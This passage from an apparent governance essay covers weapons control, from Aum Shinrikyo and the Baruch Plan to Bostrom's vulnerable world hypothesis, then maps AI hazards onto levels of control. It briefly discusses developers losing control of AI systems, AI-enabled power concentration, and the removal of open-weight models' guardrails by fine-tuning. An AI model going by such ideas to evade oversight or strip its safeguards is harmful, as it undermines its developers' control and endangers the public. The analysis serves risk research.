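Aum's chemical weapons did kill people. In June 1994 members released sarin in Matsumoto to attack judges hearing a case against the group, and eight people died. On 20 March 1995 they released it on five trains in the Tokyo subway. At least 13 people died and more than 5,000 went to hospital, many of them frightened rather than poisoned. Aum had hoped to kill far more people, but it rushed the attack because its leaders expected a police raid.

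Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members of the group for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a Center for a New American Security study. They found that much of the group's failure was organisational. Asahara gave important jobs to people he trusted, whether or not they had the skills, and this hurt the biological programme more than the chemical one. He changed plans on impulse. Members found it hard to tell him that something had not worked, and secrecy kept them from asking outside experts for help.

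The police were slow to stop Aum because Japanese law protected religious organisations, several regional forces each had part of the evidence, and for months after the Matsumoto attack detectives suspected an innocent local man whose wife was among the victims. Danzig and colleagues warn against taking much comfort from Aum's failures, because the group kept trying and was learning from its chemical work.

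Aum's case suggests that money and scientific degrees are not enough, and that a small organisation may find chemical weapons easier than biological ones, though a single case can't show how the next group would do. But a contagious agent would need to work only once. AI systems could also ease the shortage of skill that held Aum back if they gave novices expert help.

### Beyond the reach of a treaty between states

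Neither treaty did much to hinder Aum. The chemical weapons treaty was not yet in force, and Japan had no law specifically against making sarin until April 1995, a month after the subway attack. Japan had joined the biological weapons treaty in 1982 and passed a law to implement it, which made Aum's work on biological weapons a crime but did not help anyone detect it.

Both treaties require their members to forbid these weapons to everyone under their control. Prevention then depends on police, customs officers and laboratory managers, and a contagious agent could come from whichever country has the weakest enforcement. Even good policing leaves a considerable risk if enough people try. If police stop 95 percent of plots, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is about 40 percent (1 − 0.95¹⁰). International inspectors would add little, because they check what governments declare, and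 penalties on states, such as the loss of voting rights, don't deter a group that hopes to start a catastrophe.

A lone insider is even harder to detect. In the autumn of 2001, a few months after the protocol failed, somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army laboratory that worked on defences against such attacks. He killed himself in 2008, before any trial, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker worked in defensive research, which the treaty permits.

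The level of control therefore differs between the three kinds of weapon, and for each kind, it also depends on whether the aim is to stop states or private groups. In the table below, "mass harm" means thousands of deaths.

| | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fewest actors who can cause mass harm** | One nuclear-armed state | One state; Aum, a rich private group, killed about 20 people | One state, and perhaps one laboratory if the agent is contagious |
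| **Fewest who can prevent it** | All nine nuclear states to prevent use; a few suppliers and protectors to slow the spread | Nearly all states with a chemical industry, plus police against private groups | Everyone able to make the agent, or governments able to stop them; fewer if a good vaccine exists |
| **Bottleneck** | Fissile material and the plants that produce it | Some ingredients, and the large stockpile an army needs | Mainly skill and organisation |
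| **Verification** | IAEA accounting and inspections in non-nuclear states | Declarations, routine inspections and supervised destruction; challenge inspections apparently never used | No inspectorate; unchecked reports and complaints to the Security Council |
| **Record** | Nine nuclear states; no use in war since 1945 | 72,304 declared tonnes destroyed; Syria hid weapons and used them | No known attack with mass deaths since 1975; a huge Soviet programme that inspectors never found |

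## Control by humanity as a whole: proposals for a world authority

The chemical and biological treaties leave each government to police its own territory, and nobody can force a government to comply. In 1946 the United States proposed a much stronger arrangement for atomic energy, in which an international body would own and manage the dangerous materials and plants. More recently, Bostrom has argued that some future technology might require an authority with even wider powers.

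### The plan to own atomic energy

In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the American Secretary of State, James Byrnes, needed a policy to put before it. He appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency. A group of consultants led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer did most of the work. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes the resulting Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946 as the most detailed American proposal of its kind.

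The consultants thought inspection alone would fail. The Spectator (1946) gave one reason, that inspectors "would not always know what to look for". The consultants therefore wanted an Atomic Development Authority to own the world's uranium mines, refineries and plants for making fissile material, and to do all research with military uses. Countries could still run power stations under licence, using fuel the authority had "denatured" so that nobody could make a bomb from it.

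The authority's ownership would have made violations much easier to recognise. If only the authority may enrich uranium, any national enrichment plant is a violation, whatever its stated purpose. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, the plan would have raised distinguishability.

The plan had two weaknesses. Denaturing is not technically possible, as Zaidi and Dafoe point out, although people at the time believed it was. The consultants also wanted to spread the authority's plants among several countries, so that no country would be left with all of them if the authority collapsed. This made joining safer for each great power, but it would probably have placed bomb-making plants on Soviet soil before the Soviet Union had any of its own.

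### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch said he would not be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas. On 14 June 1946 he told the commission, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946)). He proposed a harsher version of the plan. Private companies would keep most mining and refining, and a survey of uranium resources would come first. Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack.

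Under the United Nations Charter, any of the five great powers could veto such a punishment. Baruch wanted to remove the veto in atomic matters. The Australian minister Evatt quoted him in *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the dispute over the veto was pointless. If a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war with it, and a Security Council vote would hardly matter. Zaidi and Dafoe agree, and add that Baruch had stressed the issue so much in public that he had little room to compromise. The critics were right about the great powers, but a great power can also use its veto to protect a smaller violator, as Russia later did for Syria.

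The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied on 19 June with a plan to ban atomic weapons. States would destroy their bombs within three months. Each government would punish violators under its own laws, and the Security Council would oversee the system, with its permanent members keeping their veto. The United States was the only country with bombs, so it alone would have had to give anything up at the start.

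The two governments disagreed most seriously over who should go first. N.Z. Press Association's *Control of Atomic Energy* reported that Baruch wanted adequate controls in place before the United States stopped making bombs and disposed of those it had. Gromyko wanted the bombs destroyed before any serious inspection. Each had proposed an order of steps that would leave his own side better off if it quit halfway. The Americans could have quit after a survey of Soviet uranium, when they would have known what to attack and still had the bombs. If the Soviet Union had quit after American disarmament, it would have removed its rival's main advantage without opening its own plants.

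Henry Wallace, the American Secretary of Commerce, compared the Baruch Plan to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium. He said the United States was asking to see both cards before deciding whether to keep playing.

Negotiators can sometimes solve this problem by dividing a deal into small matched steps, so that neither side gets far ahead. In December 1945 American officials drafted a plan in which one stage could begin before the previous one had finished. But the two sides' concessions differed in kind, because the United States could rebuild a bomb it had dismantled, while the Soviet Union could not take back the location of a mine once it had disclosed it. Even the size of the American stockpile was a valuable secret, because the stockpile was so small.

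In December 1946, ten members of the commission voted for the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was widely understood as a veto.

### Whether the plan could have succeeded

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that there were more than enough causes for the failure. Historians believe that Stalin was fully committed to building a bomb after August 1945. He opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country and seems to have had little fear of an arms race. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Soviet documents collected in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible or even desirable.

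American support was not much firmer. Many officials wanted the bomb to offset the larger Soviet army in Europe, and expected to stay ahead for years. By mid-1946, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, the administration had lost hope and was negotiating for propaganda. They also doubt that Stalin would have tolerated monitoring thorough enough to satisfy the Americans, which is the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

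Better preparation would therefore not have been enough. Zaidi and Dafoe think that only very different circumstances might have saved the plan, such as Stalin's death in the autumn of 1945, a milder rivalry in Europe, or rough equality between the two countries' forces. There is some later evidence that equality matters. The superpowers agreed to limit their missiles in 1972, when their arsenals were much closer in size, though the limits let each keep enough weapons to destroy the other.

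This is a single case, and historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones. The effort also faced several obstacles at once, so it is hard to tell which of them alone would have stopped it. The episode is better evidence that a frightening new weapon and a terrible war briefly made a radical idea respectable. Within a year of Hiroshima, the only country with atomic bombs had officially offered to hand them over to an international body, on its own terms.

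The commission dissolved in 1952, and the weaker International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), a blog post written with superintelligent AI in mind, concludes that targeted, partial enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. The history of nuclear weapons supports this, since partial measures helped keep the number of nuclear states at nine. But those measures relied on the scarcity of fissile material, and other technologies may not require anything as scarce.

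### If nuclear weapons had been easy to make

Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines that humanity had been less lucky and Szilard had discovered that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

He would want to keep this secret, but he could not persuade other physicists to stay silent without telling them why. If the government closed every physics department, the dismissed physicists would wonder what the danger was, and some would work it out. Scientists abroad would make the same discovery. The police could never confiscate all the glass and batteries. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic version, people abandon many ruined cities, give up electricity and glass, and live among informers and police raids. In the pessimistic version,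 society falls apart until nobody can build a bomb.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means a disaster at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade.

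The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is, and Bostrom defines it by three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- No mechanism reliably solves problems between states when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and governments have very varied motives. Many pursue their own interests, and a few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

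Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

### Four ways for the world to be vulnerable

A technology could devastate civilisation in different ways, and Bostrom distinguishes four. They call for different remedies.

| Vulnerability | What goes wrong | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| "Easy nukes" (type 1) | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction | Extremely effective policing in every country, and global governance if some countries refuse to provide it |
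| "Safe first strike" (type 2a) | A few powerful actors have strong incentives to use enormous destructive power | Global governance |
| "Worse global warming" (type 2b) | Very many actors each gain from doing slight damage | Global governance to make every state regulate; ordinary policing is usually enough |
| "Surprising strangelets" (type 0) | People use a technology in good faith, and it has a hidden, fatal flaw | More careful assessment, and some way to hold others back in the meantime |

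During the Cold War, submarines carrying nuclear missiles discouraged a first strike because an attacker could not find and sink them all. In his "safe first strike" scenario, Bostrom imagines that submarines are easy to track and missile launches are hard to detect. The first attacker might then survive fairly unharmed, so each side would be tempted to attack out of fear of the other. Watching citizens more closely would not help, since the danger comes from governments. Bostrom's answer is an institution that could ban the weapons, inspect every country and, if necessary, keep a few of the weapons itself in case anyone cheats.

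In the "worse global warming" scenario, the climate is far more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it really is. The damage builds up slowly, so a government can fine polluters after they pollute, but the main difficulty is getting enough governments to do it.

"Surprising strangelets" takes its name from a hypothetical physics experiment that, against all expectations, converts the planet into an exotic form of matter. Bostrom gives a real example of such a mistake. Before the American Castle Bravo test of 1954, scientists calculated that the bomb would yield about 6 megatons, and at most 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons; they had wrongly assumed that one form of the lithium inside would contribute nothing. Better coordination alone would not prevent this kind of disaster, because even a united world would have chosen to go ahead.

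### Policing and governance strong enough

"Easy nukes" places the heaviest demands on the police. A simple estimate of the number of attacks is

attacks = people able to attack × share willing × share the police miss

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is willing to cause mass destruction and cannot be deterred. In a population of 8 billion, one in a million is 8,000 people. If each of them could make a weapon that destroys a city, and police stopped 99 percent of them, the other 80 would still destroy 80 cities. Police would have to stop 99.99 percent to bring the expected number below one. If the weapon were an engineered pathogen, one successful attack could be enough for disaster, and even at that rate there would be a 55 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9999⁸⁰⁰⁰).

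Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what such policing might involve. Everybody wears a "freedom tag", a necklace fitted with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that the system would take less than 1 percent of the world's economic output if it cost about $140 per person per year. He offers it as an example of what the worst cases might require, and leaves open whether it would be desirable overall.

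Policing of this kind would have to cover every country. If one malicious person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a state that refused to watch its citizens because it valued their privacy would endanger everyone else. Bostrom compares such a state to a failed state that shelters pirates. He therefore thinks some vulnerabilities require both remedies, with a global institution making sure every government polices effectively.

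Bostrom also thinks that waiting for proof of the danger could be fatal. Negotiating a treaty can take decades and building a surveillance system would take years, but somebody might publish a recipe for mass destruction tomorrow. The Cold War makes him doubt that fear alone will produce cooperation in time, because the superpowers built up huge arsenals even though everyone understood the danger of nuclear war. One estimate he cites, based on near misses, puts the chance of avoiding a nuclear war below half, while the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller think war was always very unlikely. If they are right, the partial measures of the Cold War look much more adequate.

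### What a singleton is

In a 2006 essay, Bostrom defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent threats to its own supremacy and effectively control the most important affairs in its territory. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superpower that nobody could resist. A set of shared rules could also qualify if it included an effective means of enforcement.

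Cooperating states, by contrast, each keep the final decision, so cooperation depends on every state that matters continuing to consent. North Korea could leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the United States could leave the nuclear deal with Iran. Under a singleton, one agency's decision is enough, and no state could leave without its permission. The Atomic Development Authority would not have been a singleton, because it would have governed one industry and relied on the great powers to punish violators.

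Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, traces the idea of a world authority back to Bertrand Russell, who wanted a single world government with a monopoly on military force. Russell saw it as the foundation for economic equality, a stable population and individual freedom. Bostrom proposes a more limited institution that would need to resolve only the most dangerous conflicts between states and could leave them to disagree about everything else. He concedes that, for the purposes of the vulnerable world hypothesis, a dominant superpower able to impose its will in an emergency would also be enough.

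### The danger of a lasting tyranny

The most serious objection to a world authority is that if it were strong enough to stop any dangerous project, it might also be strong enough to stop any opposition. Bostrom himself warns that if a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, political progress could end for good, because the rulers might never allow anyone to try an alternative. The economist Bryan Caplan argues in "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008) that past totalitarian governments had to compete with freer and richer countries, and their subjects could compare the two, but a world government would have no such neighbours.

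How much the risk of tyranny matters depends on what the authority would prevent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a world authority would cut the chance of devastation from 10 percent to 2 percent but had a 5 percent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. It would be worth having only if the tyranny were less than 1.6 times as bad as the devastation (8 ÷ 5). Bostrom's definition of devastation includes disasters from which humanity could recover, and many people would consider a permanent tyranny much worse than those. The case for a world authority is therefore stronger when the danger is extinction.

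Bostrom replies that governments could build the surveillance system in advance and leave most of it switched off. They could design it to require permission from several independent bodies before use and to show officials only the information they need. He adds that a careful project started in calm times might prevent a much worse one started in panic after an attack.

The last reply is the most persuasive, since frightened governments often do seize new powers. The others depend on safeguards that a future government could remove, and a system on standby still gives its owner the means of repression. Bostrom quotes a warning from Sanchez (2013) that even home cameras the police could activate only with a warrant would be hard to dismantle and too useful to a bad government.

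In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković adds that tyranny might create the people the system is meant to stop. His example is Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, and she comes to despise humanity so much that she invites aliens to invade. He proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant part of the apocalyptic residual, and that fighting totalitarianism would make the world safer.

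A novel is poor evidence for this, and Aum Shinrikyo developed in democratic Japan. Bostrom also gives a reason to expect only modest gains from reducing the number of would-be destroyers. Nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. Suppose that 10,000 people are willing and that the number needed is between one and 10,000, with each factor of ten equally likely. Halving the number of willing people helps only if the number needed is between 5,000 and 10,000, which has a probability of about 7.5 percent (log₁₀ 2 ÷ 4). Bostrom himself estimates that the risk would fall by 5 or 10 percent. By the same reasoning, though, a repressive system that created more such people would often add little to the risk.

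### Whether surveillance on that scale could work

Even a very accurate system would flag many innocent people, because attackers are so rare. If it identified all 8,000 would-be attackers and wrongly flagged one innocent person in 10,000, it would flag about 800,000 innocent people, or 100 for every attacker. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few cities, the public would probably support locking up 100 innocent people for every attacker. His imagined system would be less harsh, because an officer would first ask for an explanation, so many false alarms would lead only to a conversation.

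Missed attackers are the harder problem. Bostrom says the feasibility of catching attackers depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether an observer can tell them from harmless behaviour. An easy nuclear bomb might be detectable if it required an unusual arrangement of parts. Biological weapons would be much harder to detect, because a camera might record the same movements whether a scientist was working on a vaccine or a weapon. The people who run the system would also know its blind spots, and the anthrax letters of 2001 may have come from an insider of this kind.

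Governments could instead monitor a few critical points. Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not own the machines. Background checks and stricter licences would also help. He regards such measures as sensible first steps, but they protect only against dangers that depend on something scarce, and would not stop someone from making a weapon out of glass, metal and a battery.

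### Steering invention at its source

Ćirković also objects that policing and global governance deal with a technology only after someone has invented it. He would rather look inside the urn, find the black balls and leave them there. To find them, researchers would map possible technologies and show which depend on which, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game. Bostrom considers a general halt to technology hopeless, but Ćirković compares this to giving up on a broken car because it has thousands of parts, when a mechanic can repair it by knowing which parts do what and which are likely to fail.

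The mechanic, however, is working on a machine that already exists, and predictions about new technologies are much less reliable. Ćirković notes that Orville Wright said no aircraft would ever fly from New York to Paris, and takes this as a warning against declaring things impossible. It is equally a reason to doubt maps, since experts like Wright would have to draw them. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, gives another example. Admiral William Leahy, a knowledgeable naval officer who had taught physics, said the atomic bomb "will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives."

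An accurate map would create a different problem, since it would also show the apocalyptic residual where to look. Even after the map identified a dangerous branch of research, everyone able to pursue it would still have to refrain. Mapping could make this easier by identifying the danger while only a few laboratories could do the work, as with mirror bacteria. It is better seen as an aid to control than as a substitute for it, and Ćirković presents it as an addition to Bostrom's proposals.

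### Many institutions instead of one

Sundaram notes that funders, employers, professional bodies, laws and shared habits already influence what scientists build. She wants reformers to use all of these influences, including how scientists learn to think about their responsibilities, instead of choosing between leaving science alone and putting it under a central authority. She points out that even Russell and Einstein, who favoured world government, left behind the Pugwash Conferences on science and world affairs, a loose network of national groups with different methods and sources of money.

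Several imperfect barriers can be very effective together. If funders, suppliers, laboratory managers and police each independently stopped 80 percent of dangerous projects, only one in 625 would get through (0.2⁴). Nobody would have the power to become a tyrant, and one institution's mistake would not ruin the system.

But the barriers are independent only for people who have to pass all of them. Aum Shinrikyo had its own money and laboratories and no wish to publish, so it avoided most of them at once. Professional norms also do little to restrain a government that expects to gain from striking first. Sundaram's approach seems strongest for accidents and for well-meaning researchers, who probably do most dangerous work. It handles Bostrom's worst cases less well, though she is right that focusing on them can lead people to neglect existing tools.

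### Developing the protection first

All these proposals try to control people who could misuse a technology. Developing a defence in time can reduce the number of people who need controlling, which is the aim of differential technology development. Sandberg finds an early version among the Mohists, a philosophical school in ancient China, who spread knowledge of defensive warfare in the hope of making aggression impractical. He distinguishes safety technologies, which make another technology less harmful, from defences against it and substitutes for it.

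Cleaner indoor air is a possible defence against pandemics, and Bostrom includes better air filters among the technologies worth promoting. If each infected person infects R₀ others on average, an outbreak shrinks once protective measures prevent more than this share of infections:

share needed = 1 − 1/R₀

For a disease with an R₀ of 3, stopping an outbreak requires preventing about 67 percent of infections. Filters that prevented half of all infections would reduce the average number of people each case infects from 3 to 1.5, and vaccines, masks or tests would then have to prevent a little over a third of the rest. A country could install the filters without a treaty, and they would still work if a laboratory on another continent released the pathogen, so the country's safety would depend less on everyone else's restraint.

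By the same formula, the share is 93 percent for a disease as contagious as measles, with an R₀ of about 15, and filters would contribute much less. They would also do nothing against an agent that spread through food or attacked crops, and an attacker who knew about the filters might choose such an agent. Poor countries might be unable to afford the filters.

Delaying the dangerous technologies is harder still, because people need some idea beforehand of which ones are dangerous. Some cases are fairly clear. Bostrom advises against research on enriching uranium with lasers, because smaller and cheaper plants would help states build bombs, and slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for that. But dangerous discoveries can come from harmless-looking work. Australian researchers trying to make mice infertile accidentally produced a far deadlier form of mousepox.

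Nielsen uses the term "recipes for ruin" for simple, cheap instructions that a small group could follow to do catastrophic damage. He suspects that no technology could protect against some of them. His extreme example, which he considers implausible, is an easy way to make a large black hole on Earth. He considers self-replicating machines that consume their surroundings a more serious possibility. Without a technological defence, the only protection would probably be to suppress the research leading to such a recipe, and every country capable of that research would have to take part.

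## Which level of control each AI hazard needs

Few of the dangers people attribute to AI are as simple as Nielsen's recipes for ruin. A terrorist who gets help from a chatbot, a company that loses control of its system and a government that uses AI to entrench itself are different problems, and different people would have to act to prevent each one. Chin and colleagues mention three common categories: misuse, misalignment (systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend) and structural risks, which come from the way many actors interact. Structural risks include racing, excessive power for one actor and a gradual loss of human influence, and they do not all need the same level of control.

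### Who can cause and who can prevent each hazard

One person with access to a capable enough model can misuse it. As long as only a few companies have such models and run them on their own computers, those companies can refuse dangerous requests and close accounts. But a criminal can try each company in turn, so the weakest safeguard matters most. If four companies each block 99 percent of dangerous requests and a fifth blocks 60 percent, someone who tries all five will get help at least 40 percent of the time.

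Refusals matter much less once somebody releases a comparable open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out that users can easily and cheaply remove a model's guardrails by fine-tuning it, or training it a little further on new data. Prevention then depends on the police or on suppliers of other things the attacker needs, such as made-to-order DNA.

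A developer can lose control of its own system even if everyone else behaves well. It can also prevent this on its own, by testing the system, confining it or not building it. But its caution protects the world only from its own system, so every other developer with a similar system has to be just as careful.

If the rivals in an AI race are all companies in one country, that country's government can slow them all with a law. If they are states, every state close to the lead has to hold back, because one that pauses alone may fall behind. Better safety methods will not necessarily make the race less dangerous. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a model by Stafford and colleagues (2022), part arms race and part patent race, in which spending on safety can increase the overall risk because it encourages rivals to deploy less mature systems sooner. The danger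 is particularly great when the rivals are closely matched.

*Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021) distinguishes AI races from collective tasks, such as developing common technical platforms, in which the actors' interests mostly align. Those tasks need little enforcement.

A single company or state could also use AI to gain excessive power. AI Impacts worried about a government that controlled the first superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability. The government's leaders might build in values that favoured their own country or political allies, or might direct the system themselves. They could choose not to, but it would be unwise to rely on that. Otherwise, someone else must be strong enough to stop them, such as courts, legislators, the staff who run the system, or rival states.

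Hendrycks and colleagues (2025; also described by Hatz) propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival states would deter one another from seeking dominance through superintelligence by threatening to attack the infrastructure it runs on. One capable rival might be enough to stop an attempt, but its attack might also start a war.

Control by a single actor cannot remedy the hazard of excessive power, because a company or state able to stop misuse, accidents and racing everywhere would already have the power that people fear.

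Humans can gradually lose influence without anyone intending harm, an accident occurring or an AI system seizing power. Chin and colleagues summarise the argument of Kulveit and colleagues (2025) that the economy, culture and states could each stop serving human preferences as AI spreads through them. People might end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". For example, a government that depends on its citizens' work and taxes has a reason to listen to them, and that reason weakens if machines produce most of the wealth. Chin and colleagues stress that people can lose control through disruption alone.

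Each deployment adds only a little to this loss, as when a bank automates lending or a ministry automates decisions on benefits. The hazard therefore resembles Bostrom's "worse global warming", and it can be prevented despite a few holdouts. How many countries must take part depends on how much of a disadvantage it is to keep people in charge. If the disadvantage is small, one country can protect its own citizens by law. If it is large, firms and armies that keep people in charge will lose to those that do not, and most large economies will have to act together. The evidence for this hazard is mostly theoretical, so nobody knows how large the disadvantage is.

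| Hazard | Fewest who can cause it | Fewest who can prevent it | Level of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by a person or small group | One person with access to a capable model | All developers of such models, while none has released one openly; afterwards, suppliers of other things the attacker needs, or police everywhere | Group at first, then close to global |
| A developer losing control of its system | One developer | That developer, for its own system; every developer of similar systems, for the world | Single-actor for each system, group for the world |
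| Racing between companies or states | Two rivals | One government, if it can regulate all the racers; otherwise every rival close to the lead | Single-actor within one country, group between states |
| One actor gaining excessive power | One company or state | Institutions or rivals strong enough to check it | Group; single-actor control is itself the hazard |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Very many companies, governments and users together | Most large economies, unless one country can protect itself cheaply | Close to global, with room for a few holdouts |

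### Chips and data centres as a bottleneck

Group control appears so often in the table because few actors can build the most capable models. Klyman and Piliero compare advanced AI chips to the centrifuges that enrich uranium, since a developer cannot train a leading model without them. They estimate that more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI is in the United States and China. The supply of chips is even more concentrated. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the machines that print the finest circuits, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the majority of the most advanced chips.

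Staying at the frontier is also becoming more expensive. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the amount of computation used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If that continued until 2030, developers could train models with roughly 3,000 times as much computation as today, which few companies or states could afford.

But an actor that only wants an existing capability does not have to keep up, because it can download a model that somebody else has trained or wait until training an equivalent one becomes cheap.

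### How far open-weight models lag behind

Downloading takes the least money and skill. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of the research group Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Users can reach closed models only through the developer's own service. The gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's index of general capability, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI comparison had found a lag of three months.

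Government testers have found somewhat longer lags. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested models' skill at cyberattacks and found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, was four to seven months behind the frontier. It had found a gap of six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. In April, the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of tests, since developers can tune a model to do well on familiar ones.

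By any of these figures, safeguards at the leading companies keep a new capability from the public for less than a year. That delay can still be useful, because if a closed model can find flaws in common software, its developer can help defenders repair them before an open-weight model can find them too. Four to seven months is enough time to fix many programs, but not enough for every hospital and power company to install the fixes. Defences against a new pathogen usually take longer.

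The lag would grow if the handful of companies behind the best open-weight models chose to stop publishing them. But getting them all to stop is a mutual-restraint task, because a single company that kept publishing could supply everyone, and nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied.

### How fast the cost of training falls

Even if nobody published a model, others could eventually train an equivalent one for less money, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that estimated this improvement, called algorithmic progress, at roughly two- to sixfold a year.

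Suppose a training run costs C today and the cost of matching it falls by a factor of r every year. After t years,

cost = C ÷ rᵗ

If the cost of a $100 million training run falls threefold a year, the same run will cost about $1.2 million after four years (100 million ÷ 81). If the cost falls sixfold a year, it will be about $77,000 (100 million ÷ 1,296). A few dozen organisations might be willing to spend $100 million, thousands of companies and universities could afford $1.2 million, and many individuals could raise $77,000. The calculation leaves out cheaper chips, which would lower these figures, and the cost of staff and failed experiments, which would raise them.

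Nobody knows r very precisely. Epoch AI judges that the compute needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more, but warns that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for models that matched an earlier one with less compute. It found reductions of twofold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold, but calls this method "quite unreliable".

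The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates halting the development of superintelligence. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) examines models from 2023 to 2025 and finds a fall of 16- to 60-fold a year. This figure includes improvements in the later stages of training, whereas the older estimate of threefold covers only the first stage. At 60-fold a year, the $100 million run would cost less than $8 after four years, which is hard to believe, and the rate may not last that long because it was measured over only two years.

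A rate of efficiency gain measured at one scale of training may also not hold at another. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), an earlier study estimated a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency over ten years, but the gain for very small training runs may have been only 20-fold. That is about 2.7-fold a year for the large runs and 1.35-fold for the small ones. The small runs used only about 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations, whereas Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵, so we can infer little from them about copying a leading model.

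GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 on Epoch AI's index, and Epoch AI estimates that it took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released less than six months later, scores 148 and took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly an eleventh as many. Epoch AI marks its training estimate for GPT-5 as speculative, and one pair of models cannot establish a trend.

The source of the savings also affects how much control the leading companies have. Epoch AI suggests that most of the savings may come from better training data rather than cleverer methods. Some developers get good data by training their models on another model's answers, which is called distillation. If much of the saving depends on distillation, the leading companies could slow their followers by limiting what outsiders can collect from their models, but they have much less influence if it comes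 from published methods.

Building the most advanced AI is getting more expensive, while matching older models is getting cheaper, and this affects the hazards differently. Racing and excessive power depend mostly on having better AI than everyone else, so the bottleneck in chips may keep the number of important actors small for years. Misuse requires only a model capable enough to be dangerous. A model that can help a novice make a weapon remains dangerous after better models exist, and each year more people can obtain one like it. Group control over misuse is therefore likely to be temporary unless defences improve or some other bottleneck remains.

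### A trial of AI help for laboratory novices

How urgent this is depends on how much AI helps a would-be attacker. AI models do well on written tests of biological knowledge, but laboratory work also requires handling cells and equipment. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, help with this practical work.

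Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Of these, 76, chosen at random, could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence, though the virus they produced is not known to cause disease. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The people judging the results did not know who had used AI.

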